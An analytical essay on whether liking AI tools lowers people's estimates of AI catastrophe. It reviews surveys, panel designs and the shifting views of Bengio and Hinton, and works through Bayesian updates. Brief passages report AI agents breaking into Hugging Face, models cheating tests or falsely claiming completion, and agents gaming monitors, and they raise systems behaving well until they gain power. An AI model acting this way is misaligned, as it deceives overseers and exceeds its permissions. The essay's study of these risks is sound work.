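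If bad news about a risk makes people like a thing less, these parents should have wanted the tools less. They did not, which is some evidence against a strong affect heuristic here. However, the amount a parent will pay is not a rating of benefit. A father who has come to dislike AI tools may still buy one because he fears his daughter will fall behind classmates who have it. That fear would also explain why he would welcome a rule that applied to everyone.

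### Trying ChatGPT

In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had people experience AI's benefits directly instead of reading about them. In July 2023, 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions about a complicated text. The researchers encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 to work without it. Everyone then answered questions about AI.

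| Question | Kind of answer | Difference in the ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity; the government should limit some forms of AI | Agreement | 7 to 10 percentage points lower |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI; AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | Agreement | 5 to 8 points higher |
| I will lose my job to technology, or to someone better with technology, within five years | Likelihood | No detectable difference overall |

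The researchers had predicted the opposite, that people who used ChatGPT would become more negative about AI. Because participants were randomly assigned to use it, the difference in views of AI as a threat is good evidence that a short, useful experience with an AI tool can make people less inclined to call AI a danger to humanity. Among studies of AI, this result is the closest to the programmer's case.

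Participants said how far they agreed with a statement, and the researchers reduced the five possible answers to agreement or not. This is still far from an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. The only questions about likelihood concerned the participants' own jobs, and the average answer to those did not change.

That contrast would fit the idea that a good feeling changes how threatening AI seems more than how likely people think a particular event is. But the job questions are a poor test of this idea. Few people expected to lose their jobs to begin with, so there was little room for a decrease. The average also combined opposite results for women and men. Fear of losing one's job to someone with better technological skills was lower among women who used ChatGPT (7%, compared with 13% in the control group) and slightly higher among men who used it (10%, compared with 8%).

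We also don't know that feeling caused the change in views of the threat. The great majority of those who used ChatGPT rated it useful or very useful, so many of them probably liked it, but they may also have learned about its limitations. When the researchers asked everyone what mattered most in dealing with AI's effects on jobs, the ChatGPT group wrote slightly more about the technology's limitations. Someone who had imagined something close to a human mind, and then saw the ChatGPT of 2023 mishandle an email, had a reason to think it less dangerous for the time being. Haslberger and colleagues did not ask how much people enjoyed the tasks, so they could not check whether perceived threat fell most among people who enjoyed ChatGPT or among people who noticed its faults.

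All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts, although 23% said they never used them. Complete beginners might have reacted more strongly. Participants answered the questions right after the tasks, so the effect may have faded within days. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government*, an account of the study, also cautions that perceived risk to jobs may rise as companies use more powerful AI more widely.

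A small study suggests that experience with a chatbot does not always change people's views of AI in general. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested notices that point out risks while people use a chatbot. Of 45 participants, 27 later said they were more cautious about its responses, scrutinized them more or trusted them less, 13 kept the view they already had, and five reported no lasting change. The researchers concluded that the notices changed how people judged particular answers but left their overall trust in AI largely intact. If pleasant experiences likewise affect only people's views of the tool they used, the programmer's enjoyment should affect her catastrophe estimate less than the ChatGPT experiment might suggest.

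### Comparing users with non-users

It would be much cheaper to ask people whether they use AI and compare users' and non-users' answers about risk. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) cites earlier work in which frequent users trusted generative AI more and saw less risk in it. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) predicts from similar findings that Americans with more experience of ChatGPT will be less concerned about AI. In *Are the robots taking over?*, Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) argue that lack of education about AI is one of the greatest drivers of concern about existential risk, though they did not test this.

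But people choose whether to use AI, and those who worry less may be more likely to start. Suppose 1,000 people have never used it. Half are calm and rate its risk 3 out of 10, and half are worried and rate it 7. Over the next year, 400 of the calm people and 100 of the worried people start using AI, and nobody's opinion changes.

In a survey at the end of the year, users would rate the risk at 3.8 on average and non-users at 6.2. This 2.4-point gap comes entirely from who started using AI. Even if using AI had raised every user's rating by a full point, users would average 4.8 and still seem less worried than non-users.

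Worry may well keep people from starting to use AI. *Examining the diffusion of innovations from a dynamic, differential-effects perspective* reports a three-wave survey of employees in which concern about job security was associated with increasingly negative attitudes toward adopting AI. Controlling for age, education or occupation helps only if these variables capture whatever made some people more worried than others to begin with.

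Repeated surveys do not solve the problem if they question different people each time, because the group of users changes as AI spreads. If another 200 worried people in the example start using AI in the second year, the average risk rating among users rises from 3.8 to 4.7, although again nobody has changed their mind. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) uses British government surveys from 2023 and 2024 and states that they did not follow the same people.

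Something like this may explain a result in *Americans are using AI, but they still don't trust it*, a series of 14 surveys by the company Conjointly. Trust in AI declined in late 2025 among people who used or had tried ChatGPT, but stayed about the same among other people. Experienced users may have grown disillusioned, or more sceptical people may have joined them. Either way, the decline shows that users as a group do not simply grow more trusting as AI becomes more useful to them. By August 2025, 80% of American users said AI tools made them more productive, 20 points more than a year earlier, according to the University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025).

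### Following the same people

A panel study questions the same people several times, so a change in who uses AI can't be mistaken for a change of mind. Most panels on AI have measured something other than risk. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) surveyed employees of an American state transport department before they received Microsoft's assistant Copilot and again in the eighth week of the trial, with 16 questions on usefulness, ease of use, trust and the intention to use it. *Testing a dynamic model of trust in AI*, by Yamamoto, Xu and colleagues, tracked trust among American employees over three waves. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) describes yearly interviews and surveys of Chinese painters since 2021 about their attitudes to AI in creative work.

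In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), participants in two courses rated several risks of AI in education, and their willingness to use it, before and after use. Willingness changed little, but one perceived risk declined, and the researchers suggest that direct experience may have raised confidence in the accuracy or usefulness of AI's answers. Such a drop could be reasonable, since a student who checks an assistant's answers for weeks learns how often it is wrong, though she learns much less about whether future systems will escape human control.

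*Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage* documents a panel survey that may provide better evidence. The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien in Tübingen, Germany, surveyed Americans in six waves between September 2024 and July 2025 about their use of generative AI, their knowledge of it and their attitudes to it. Researchers could use such data to check whether a person's use of AI increases before or after their worries about it shrink. The institute lists several analyses as in progress.

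Even in a panel, a drop in perceived risk among people who start using AI may not be due to use. A reassuring news story may have lowered their perceived risk first and led them to try AI. Ratings may also fall among both users and non-users. If users' ratings drop from 5 to 4.4 over a year while non-users' ratings drop from 6 to 5.5, only 0.1 of the users' 0.6-point drop could be due to use.

### A panel that would test catastrophe estimates

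None of these studies reports how people's estimates of catastrophic risk changed as they grew more enthusiastic about AI, and no published study appears to do so. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on surveys and 12.4% used survey experiments. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in every area, was almost absent from the empirical work.

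A suitable panel could start with 1,500 people who want an AI coding tool but have never used one. The researchers would randomly assign 500 to get a pleasant version immediately, 500 to get a tedious version with the same model but a slow, awkward interface, and 500 to wait a year. The first two groups would do the same tasks and see the same successes and mistakes. If estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell further in the group with the pleasant version, the extra fall would have to come from enjoyment, because that group would have learned no more about AI than the other. If estimates fell in both groups but not in the waiting group, the shared fall could come from what people had learned.

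Every two months, all 1,500 participants would estimate the probability of the same event, worded the same way each time, such as AI killing more than half of humanity before 2100. They would also answer separate questions about how risky AI is, how much they like it, how much they fear it, and whether its development should go ahead. Liking and fear need separate questions because many people feel both. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77% of respondents were enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots and 70% were worried about the risks, so at least 47% must have been both. The researchers would also ask for the probability of an equally deadly pandemic. If both estimates fell, the cause would probably be a better mood or greater optimism in general.

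Since many catastrophe estimates are small, the researchers should compare odds instead of percentage points. The programmer's drop from 20% to 5% cuts the odds from 1:4 to 1:19, almost fivefold. A drop from 2% to 0.4% cuts the odds by about the same factor, but it is less than two percentage points. If individual changes in the natural logarithm of the odds have a standard deviation of 1.5, a panel with 500 people in each group would give the researchers about an 80% chance of detecting an effect that lowers a typical estimate from 5% to 3.9%.

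Studying people who work on AI would require a different panel, because hardly any of them are new to these tools. Researchers could survey them at fixed intervals and record which of the participants' projects had succeeded or failed since the previous survey.

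## Reported cases: catastrophe estimates that fell as enthusiasm grew

Until someone runs such a panel, the closest evidence is people's own accounts of changing their minds. None of the cases below is as clear as the programmer's, because some people give figures but don't mention liking AI more, while others describe growing confidence in their own work but give no figures.

A fall in someone's estimate has four possible explanations. The person may have found new evidence about safety. A good feeling about a tool or project may have carried over to the estimate. The person may have an incentive to sound hopeful, such as a job or a need for funding. The question may also have changed, so the two answers concern different events. Several of these can be true at once. A public statement can show the order of events and the person's stated reasons, but not what caused the change.

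People are also more likely to announce a change of mind than an unchanged view. Suppose 1,000 people follow AI closely, and over a year 50 become less worried, 50 become more worried and 900 stay the same. If one in five of those who changed writes about it, but only one in a hundred of the others does, there will be 20 posts about changed views and 9 about unchanged ones. A reader would think that most people had changed their minds, when only a tenth had. Journalists add to this, since a famous pessimist who turns hopeful makes a better story than one who doesn't. The cases therefore can't show how common such changes are.

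### Yoshua Bengio and his research at LawZero

The best-documented case is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal whose work helped lay the foundations of modern AI. He has described becoming more alarmed about AI and later more hopeful.

Before 2023, Bengio believed that people would enjoy the benefits of AI long before dangerous systems arrived. He had read some of the research on AI safety, and one of his students had told him about the risks. In an April 2026 interview, Rob Wiblin asked why he had paid so little attention to them. Bengio replied that he had been working on making AI smarter, and "you want to feel good about your work."

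Bengio was experimenting with ChatGPT in early 2023, Pomeroy and Whiting (2026) write in their introduction to another interview. He became alarmed, whereas people in the British experiment who tried ChatGPT became less inclined to call AI a threat. He told Wiblin that after ChatGPT came out he could no longer hide the danger from himself, and that love for his children helped him overcome an unconscious drive to look away.

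In January 2026, Bengio said his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). Three years earlier he had felt "desperate" because he had no idea how anyone could fix the problem. He credited the change to his work at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in 2025 to develop what he calls Scientist AI, a system that estimates what is true but has no goals of its own. He gave no probability of catastrophe for either date.

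Bengio himself gives new evidence as the reason. He told Wiblin that his growing confidence came mostly from about eight months of mathematical work, which turned his intuitions into precise conditions for safety. LawZero published the argument in July 2026. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* describes a system that learns to distinguish "someone claimed X is true" from "X is true" and that training never rewards for the real-world consequences of its answers. According to the paper, the system therefore has no incentive to manipulate people through its predictions, and the chance that training would make it dangerous is extremely small under stated conditions.

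If the mathematics is right and engineers can meet the conditions, this is a good reason to think a safe design exists, but a weaker reason to think companies will use it in time. In the full transcript from Wiblin's 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio says a full-scale model would cost billions of dollars. LawZero has raised about $35 million from philanthropists. Adapting an existing model would be much cheaper but would lose the mathematical guarantee, although Bengio thinks it would probably still be fine.

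Some readers of the interview doubted that Scientist AI could compete. One compared two armies, one with a system that advises soldiers where to aim and the other with a system that shoots, and expected the second to win. This reader had noticed that Bengio described recent work on extending the design to systems that act, with the same kind of guarantee, but didn't see how such a system could perform as well without direct training by reward. Bengio acknowledged to Goldman that few researchers who focus on catastrophic risk share his optimism.

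Bengio's feelings about his work may also have influenced his optimism. He told Wiblin that deciding to act saved him from his anxiety about his children's future. But he began to focus on the problem in 2023, while his optimism rose mainly in 2025 and 2026, when the mathematics was progressing, so relief at taking action doesn't fit the timing very well. Satisfaction with the mathematics would fit, but it would have grown as the mathematics progressed, so we can't tell from the timing whether the satisfaction or the progress mattered.

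Bengio's explanation of why he once worried too little also fits desirability bias better than the affect heuristic, because he describes a wish for his work to be beneficial. He did not say that the same wish explains why he worries less now.

Anyone who leads a research nonprofit has an incentive to present its approach as promising, but also to present the danger as serious, because otherwise nobody would need the approach. These incentives push a stated estimate in opposite directions, so we can't infer from them what Bengio believes.

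A catastrophe estimate can seem to fall further than it did if the question changes. Bengio told Wiblin that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship is now probably more likely than loss of control, because he sees a way to avoid unintended loss of control. Suppose someone gives 20% to loss of control and 10% to a dictatorship, counted as separate outcomes. If a new safety method cuts the first figure to 8%, dictatorship becomes the likelier of the two, although its own probability hasn't changed, and the total falls from 30% to 18%. A friend who asks about "AI catastrophe" before the discovery and "loss of control" after it will hear 30% and then 8%, and may overestimate how much more optimistic the person has become.

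Bengio's optimism has also not made him more willing to accept the risk. He told Wiblin that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable, and asked companies not to let AI systems they can't trust design the next generation. A later CBS News interview with him is headlined *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

Wiblin objected in general to explaining people's beliefs by their motives. People who worry about AI can say that those who disagree just want to feel good about their work, but critics say similar things about the people who worry, for example that they have read too much science fiction or want to believe that their safety work is important. Wiblin finds such explanations of his own views unconvincing and doesn't expect them to persuade other people about theirs. Bengio agreed that the arguments need to be answered one by one.

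### Geoffrey Hinton's hopes and figures

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has also become more hopeful, but the probabilities he states have hardly changed. In May 2023, he told reporters that he was "not that optimistic" because he knew of no case in which less intelligent things controlled more intelligent ones (Fortune, 2023).

Two years later, Geoffrey Hinton had found an example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that a baby controls its mother, and he suggested that developers give AI "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). At the same event, he said it wasn't clear to him how anyone could do this technically, according to ABC 17 News.

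Hinton did not give a clearly lower estimate when he presented his new idea. Palmer's column on the speech, *Enriching generative AI with proprietary data*, noted that Hinton was still giving odds of 10% to 20% that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. A month earlier, he had put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20%, according to Digital Watch's session summary, *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). We can't count this as a fall, because the estimates overlap and concern different events, and only the earlier one has a deadline.

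In December 2025, Hinton said he had held his view about maternal AI for only a few months (Zhao, 2025). In an interview with Alex Kantrowitz, he called himself "more optimistic than I was a year or two ago". CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI safety* quotes this remark without dating it. He was more optimistic because it might be possible to design AI that cares about people, and because Bengio's method of building systems that only make predictions might be usable. He said he had seen no possibilities at all a year or two earlier.

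Hinton's reasons suggest that a solution might exist, but they are not observations of safer AI. His analogy with mothers and babies relies on facts that were already known in 2023. It answered an objection of his own, which can justify some change of mind, but it is weak evidence about what engineers can build. He does not say in any of these statements that he has come to like AI products more, so his case is a poor example of growing enthusiasm for a tool. Nor is it a good example of enthusiasm for one's own work, since he was commenting partly on someone else's research.

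By September 2026 Hinton sounded much more urgent. He told members of the US Congress that they had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He said AI was now designing better AI and would get out of control "unless we do something". He spoke after AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

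Hinton may have changed his mind again, but the two sets of remarks are compatible. He said he was more optimistic that someone could make a superintelligent system safe, while his Washington remarks were about what will happen if governments do nothing. Someone can become more hopeful that a solution exists and also more afraid that nobody will use it. To compare his overall view at the two dates, we would need his probability of the same event by the same deadline, under the same assumption about what governments do.

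### Bloggers and alignment researchers

*My AI vibes are shifting* is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum whose author, according to a reader's comment, lowered their estimate of catastrophe from 5% to 1%. In odds, that is a drop from 1:19 to 1:99, or about fivefold, slightly larger than the programmer's.

One of the author's considerations was that chips and energy for AI cost so much that growth might not continue on trend, though the author admitted to not having done the calculation. Slower AI progress would give people more time to make it safe, so this could justify a lower estimate, especially of a catastrophe in the next few years, regardless of how much anyone enjoys using an AI tool.

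The reader who mentioned the figures couldn't see why the author's considerations should lower the estimate from 5% to 1%, and asked to hear more. We also can't tell whether the author weighed the considerations separately or formed a general impression. The word "vibes" suggests an impression, but an impression can be based on a lot of evidence.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* describes a slower change. Its author's estimate, apparently of the chance of catastrophe, has fallen over about five years, mainly because of the properties of large language models and progress in aligning them (making them pursue the goals people intend). These reasons are ordinary evidence about safety, because five years earlier researchers knew less about what kind of system would become powerful or how well their methods would work on it.

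One such property is that language models learn from human writing. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Garriga-Alonso, a former researcher at two AI safety organisations, who says that the resulting models understand human values "fairly innately". Anyone who had expected powerful AI to have no grasp of human values had good reason to become less worried. But the article disputes that this solves the problem, and a system could understand what people value without caring about it. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* guesses that the work is 10% to 20% done, judges that it is not on track to finish in time, and calls for more than doubling the field's growth rate.

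*An Explication of Alignment Optimism* is perhaps the closest case to the programmer's. Its author is amazed at how capable current models are and "how much I basically trust them", and feels that the course of AI development must give some reason for optimism. But the author concludes that most of this trust comes from what the models can't do, since they couldn't seize power if they tried.

That source of trust will disappear if AI becomes capable enough. The author also says that casual optimists don't answer the main worry of more pessimistic researchers, that long training by reward, together with a system's reflection on itself, will produce AI that pursues the wrong goals. The programmer could ask herself whether she would still trust her coding tool if it could do serious harm.

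None of these writers gives both before-and-after estimates and an account of coming to like AI over the same period. The writer who gives figures cites economics, and the writer who describes trusting current models is wary of that trust. Bengio describes growing confidence and a growing commitment to his own research, but gives no figures.

### People who like AI and stay worried

Many people are enthusiastic about building or using AI but still fear it. Wiblin told Bengio that staff at the leading AI companies seemed to him pleased with how well their everyday methods for controlling models work, but scared of what will happen when models can outsmart them. AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 publicly expressed worry about the technology they help build. But their signatures don't show how likely they think a catastrophe is, and people can work at an AI company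 without enjoying it.

Dan Selsam, who works on making AI more capable at OpenAI, has published a statement about the risks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, quoted it to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. In the quoted passage, Selsam warns that researchers and engineers are rapidly becoming more dependent on AI (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Heavy use of AI is part of what worries him, whereas the programmer might take handing over chores to AI as a reason to relax.

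A user could correctly notice that each new version of an AI model behaves better and still conclude that the total danger has grown. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become better aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, but describes the improvement as too small for the higher stakes. If a model disobeys its instructions half as often but people trust it with ten times as many important tasks, the number of failures rises fivefold.

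These cases show that enthusiasm doesn't always make people complacent, but the affect heuristic doesn't claim that it does. The experiments with one-sided texts found only shifts in average ratings. A worried engineer who loves her tools might have been even more worried if she had hated them. Testing this would require comparing her with similar engineers who enjoy the work less.

### Estimates that rose

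If liking AI can lower someone's estimate of catastrophic risk, disliking it should raise that estimate. Several people have become more worried about AI, and their cases are as hard to interpret as those of people whose estimates fell.

*The Education of a Doomer* (2026) explains why a blogger who had been generally optimistic and excited about AI became "extremely concerned". In each section, on economics, alignment, control and stagnation, the author states an earlier belief, the reason for it and why it changed. The section on control covers writing, software engineering and deferring to AI. A growing dislike of AI could have made the author more pessimistic about all these subjects at once, just as a growing liking could make someone more optimistic. Separate discoveries about each subject could also have added up to a general dislike. The post's format partly guards against the first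 possibility, since listing risks and benefits separately weakened the link between them in King and Slovic's experiment.

*Have we already lost?* (2026) reports that its author and others around them have become more pessimistic about the AI safety community's plan as it stood in 2024, but it still answers its title question with no. Pessimism about a plan is also different from a higher estimate of catastrophe, because people who give up on one plan may find another.

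Kokotajlo told the subcommittee that he had resigned from OpenAI partly because he lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, and partly so that he could speak more freely. Losing confidence in a company is unpleasant and may make someone like its products less, but it can also be a conclusion from evidence. If the developers of a powerful system are careless, an accident is more likely, and an employee who sees this should raise their estimate of the risk even if the product is excellent. Kokotajlo gave the senators an estimate of about 50% by the end of 2028, but this was the chance that AI will automate the whole research process, not the chance of a catastrophe.

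His reason for speaking freely also shows how incentives can change what people say in public without changing what they think. An employee who sounds more worried after leaving an AI company may have held the same view all along, and so may someone who sounds more hopeful after joining one.

The economics blogger Noah Smith is one of the few people to mention his mood. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he writes that an earlier post was gloomier because he "was in a bad mood", so by his own account an incidental feeling affected what he wrote about AI. But that post was about a future in which AI surpasses people and leaves them comfortable but powerless. Smith separately says he is much more worried than he was three years ago about AI killing everyone, and he doesn't attribute that worry to his mood.

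## How far a useful tool or promising work should move an estimate

People who change their estimates can usually give a reason, but the reason may be too weak for the size of the change. Bayes' rule determines how much an estimate should change once someone has stated how probable a catastrophe seemed beforehand and how strongly a new observation bears on it. According to the University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule*, this removes subjectivity from the updating, but not from the starting probabilities.

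### The calculation in odds

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that something will happen with the probability that it won't. A 10% chance of catastrophe means odds of 1 to 9. After an observation,

new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if a catastrophe is coming, divided by its probability if none is coming. The examples below all start from a 10% probability of catastrophe and use invented ratios.

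| Observation | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool is useful, which is equally probable either way | 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| A tool is useful, which is more probable if AI is becoming dangerously capable | 1.5 | 1 to 6 | 14% |
| A safety test goes well, which is half as probable if a catastrophe is coming | 0.5 | 1 to 18 | 5% |

In the first row, a helpful tool is no evidence either way, because companies would be selling helpful tools whether or not later systems end in disaster. In the second, the tool's usefulness is a sign of capability, and AI would have to be very capable to cause a catastrophe. Someone who had doubted that AI would become that capable should worry more after finding the tool so useful, however much she enjoys using it.

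A fall from 10% to 2%, or from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 1 to 49, requires a likelihood ratio of about 0.18. The observation would have to be more than five times as probable if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. The programmer who went from 20% to 5% needs a ratio of about 0.21, or an observation nearly five times as probable if no catastrophe is coming. Finishing a project she had put off for a year does not differ that much in probability between the two cases.

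She can test her ratios by asking what she would have concluded if the tool had disappointed her. Suppose that such a useful tool had a 90% chance of existing by now if a catastrophe is coming and a 60% chance if not, which gives the ratio of 1.5. The chances of a disappointing tool are then 10% and 40%, a ratio of 0.25, which would lower an estimate of 10% to just under 3%. On these numbers, she should become more worried if the tool is useful and less worried if it disappoints her.

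Someone else might lower her estimate of the risk after using a good tool because the tool behaves well. That is consistent too, as long as a badly behaved tool would have raised her estimate. But it is inconsistent to lower it after a good experience because AI is pleasant, and also after a bad one because AI is overrated. If she expects to be less worried in April whatever happens, she should already be less worried in January.

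People can also move an estimate too far by counting the same evidence many times. Likelihood ratios multiply when the observations are independent, both if a catastrophe is coming and if none is. Suppose that one day of good behaviour by the tool has a ratio of 0.98, which barely changes the estimate. Ninety independent days would have a combined ratio of 0.16 and reduce an estimate of 10% to less than 2%. But the programmer's 90 days all involve the same model, the same user and similar tasks. If the tool behaved well for the first 30 days, it would probably behave well for the next 60 whatever later systems turn out to be like, so those 60 days add little evidence.

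Professionals could make this mistake too. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that safety studies often share assumptions, methods and data. Even if each study is correct, a developer who treats them as independent could end up far too confident that a system is safe.

### Progress in one's own work

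A safety researcher whose project is going well has a better reason to lower her estimate of AI risk than someone who enjoys using an AI tool, because her project might reduce the risk. How far she should lower it depends on how much of the total risk the project could remove.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 2% if her approach succeeds and companies adopt it, and 12% otherwise. In January, she thinks there is a 20% chance that both happen, so her total estimate is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 12% = 10%. After a good year, she raises that chance to 30%, and the total becomes 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 12% = 9%.

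The chance that her project succeeds and is adopted has risen by half, but the total risk has fallen by only one percentage point. That chance would have to reach 70% to bring the total down to 5%. This may be hard to accept for someone who thinks about the project all week, because the improvement matters much more to her working life than to the world's risk.

It also helps to estimate separately whether a method will work and whether companies will use it. Her 20% might combine a 50% chance that the method works with a 40% chance that companies use it if it does. Proof that it works would raise the combined chance only to 40%, and the total risk would still be 8%. Bengio's mathematical results, for example, are mainly evidence about whether a safe design exists.

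She should also count only the progress she didn't expect. Suppose that in January she gave her first experiment a two-in-three chance of working, and that failure would have ended the project. Her 20% chance of success and adoption already took this into account. If the experiment works, that chance rises to 30% and the total risk falls to 9%. If it fails, the total risk rises to 12%. If she had been certain that the experiment would work, its success should not change her estimate.

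Wishful thinking could also affect the figures of 2% and 12%. If other teams would probably solve the same problem without her, the gap between them is smaller than she thinks, and good news about her project should move her estimate less.

### The case for a lower estimate

A tool's usefulness is a sign of what AI is like, but useful tools may also change the risk itself. The abilities that help a programmer finish a project could also help researchers make AI safer, or help defenders repair software flaws before attackers find them. Someone who sees that AI can do such work has a legitimate reason to lower their estimate of the risk.

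*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides evidence for the first possibility. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had to reduce ten known failures in small language models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and complying with disguised harmful requests. Claude Opus 4.8 is a model from the AI company Anthropic, where two of the three authors work.

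Five agents worked on each failure. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved the model on another test the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The researchers covered seven of the failures. For all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers received $150 an hour.

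This comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, and because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the comparison as direct.

In an early test on a much larger system, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. If AI can do this much of the work of making its successors safer, safety research may keep up with AI development better than many people feared.

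Suppose someone's 10% estimate consists of 4 percentage points from failures researchers can already measure and 6 points from failures nobody has a test for. If automated research halves the first part, the total falls to 8%. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures among the problems their method can't yet handle, because the agents have no score to improve. They also worry that safety will improve more slowly than capability, since some failures may appear only in tasks that last for days and are slow to test.

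The same tools can also speed up AI development, which leaves less time to discover unknown failures. If that raised the second part from 6 points to 7, the total would be 9%. The argument about defence needs a similar correction, because a tool that finds software flaws can also help attackers.

Daily use can supply evidence about risk. A person who watches AI lose track of a two-day task may reasonably think a catastrophe this year is less likely, though the next model may not have the same limitation. She may also have expected a capable agent to delete files without asking and hide its mistakes. If it does neither, at least one of her reasons for worry was wrong.

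### What ordinary use leaves out

People mostly give coding tools tasks that are possible, so they rarely see what the tools do when a task is impossible. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' evaluations on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. Someone who gives these models routine work could be happy with them for months without seeing either behaviour.

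Developers can test for cheating, but they can't safely put a powerful AI in a position to cause serious harm just to see what it does. As Bowkis and colleagues explain, researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results apply to the real situation. This limits how much anyone can learn from a tool's good behaviour, though it isn't evidence that future systems will behave badly.

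Suppose that on 70% of the possible routes to catastrophe, today's tools would behave just as well as they would if no catastrophe were coming, because the trouble begins only with more capable systems. Then the likelihood ratio for good behaviour by today's tools can't be below 0.7, however much of it we see, and it can't lower an estimate of 10% below about 7%. To justify lowering it to 2%, a person would have to believe that today's tools would already have misbehaved noticeably on more than four-fifths of the routes.

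A long period of good behaviour is strong evidence of safety if serious failures always begin as small ones that developers notice and fix, but weak evidence if a system could behave well until it had the power to do otherwise. Two people who use the same tool and agree about everything it has done can therefore reasonably disagree about how much to lower their estimates of the risk.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training AI to produce safety research that people approve of will leave mainly the errors that people are worst at noticing. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method. That is encouraging, but the count excludes any cheating the monitors missed, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents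 were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### Checks a person can run

A person who likes AI can choose likelihood ratios to suit that feeling and get a biased estimate from a correct formula. Several checks make this harder.

The programmer could write down her estimate before she thinks about the benefits, ideally before she tries the tool. She should specify the event and the deadline, and list the observations that would raise or lower her estimate. Judging risk and benefit separately is probably not enough, since the inverse relation was just as strong when Skagerlund and colleagues had one group rate risk and another rate benefit.

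The list has better support. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) reviews ways to reduce the influence of irrelevant information on judgment. In one hiring experiment it cites, gender bias disappeared when people committed to their criteria in advance.

After using the tool, she should name the observation that changed her estimate, such as "It followed its instructions in 200 tasks, including some where cheating would have been easier", rather than a feeling such as "I feel more comfortable with it". It may help if she expects to explain her reasoning to the friend who asked. Axt and To describe a study in which groups chose an employee for a home for young offenders. Groups that expected to write a letter explaining their decision process considered more of the applicants' attributes, and did so more consistently. She should also take her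 time, since the inverse relation was weaker among students who had no time limit.

Next, she can imagine a tool she can't stand, perhaps because it is slow and irritating, with the same safety record. If that tool would have left her estimate at 20%, the drop to 5% came from liking the real one. Axt and To describe a similar question that weakened people's bias towards studies that agreed with them: would you think as highly of this study if it had reached the opposite conclusion?

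*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments on this general strategy, one on how people interpret new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Prompting people to consider the opposite corrected their bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The programmer will therefore probably gain more from asking a specific question than from resolving to be objective.

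She can also write out the opposite case, that her estimate should have risen. Perhaps the tool is more capable than she expected, and she now checks its work less often. In studies that Axt and To review, people became less overconfident about trivia questions after listing reasons their answers might be wrong. People also made better guesses about quantities such as the weight of a grand piano when they averaged their own guess with that of an imagined person who disagreed with them.

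Considering the opposite doesn't always work. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* reports an experiment in which a high starting figure had inflated people's ratings of a supplier. The technique reduced their stated likelihood of using the supplier again from 73.5% to 68.2%. It also lowered their ratings of cost, but not of service. Even the differences reported as significant are small, and they would just miss the usual threshold in a two-sided test.

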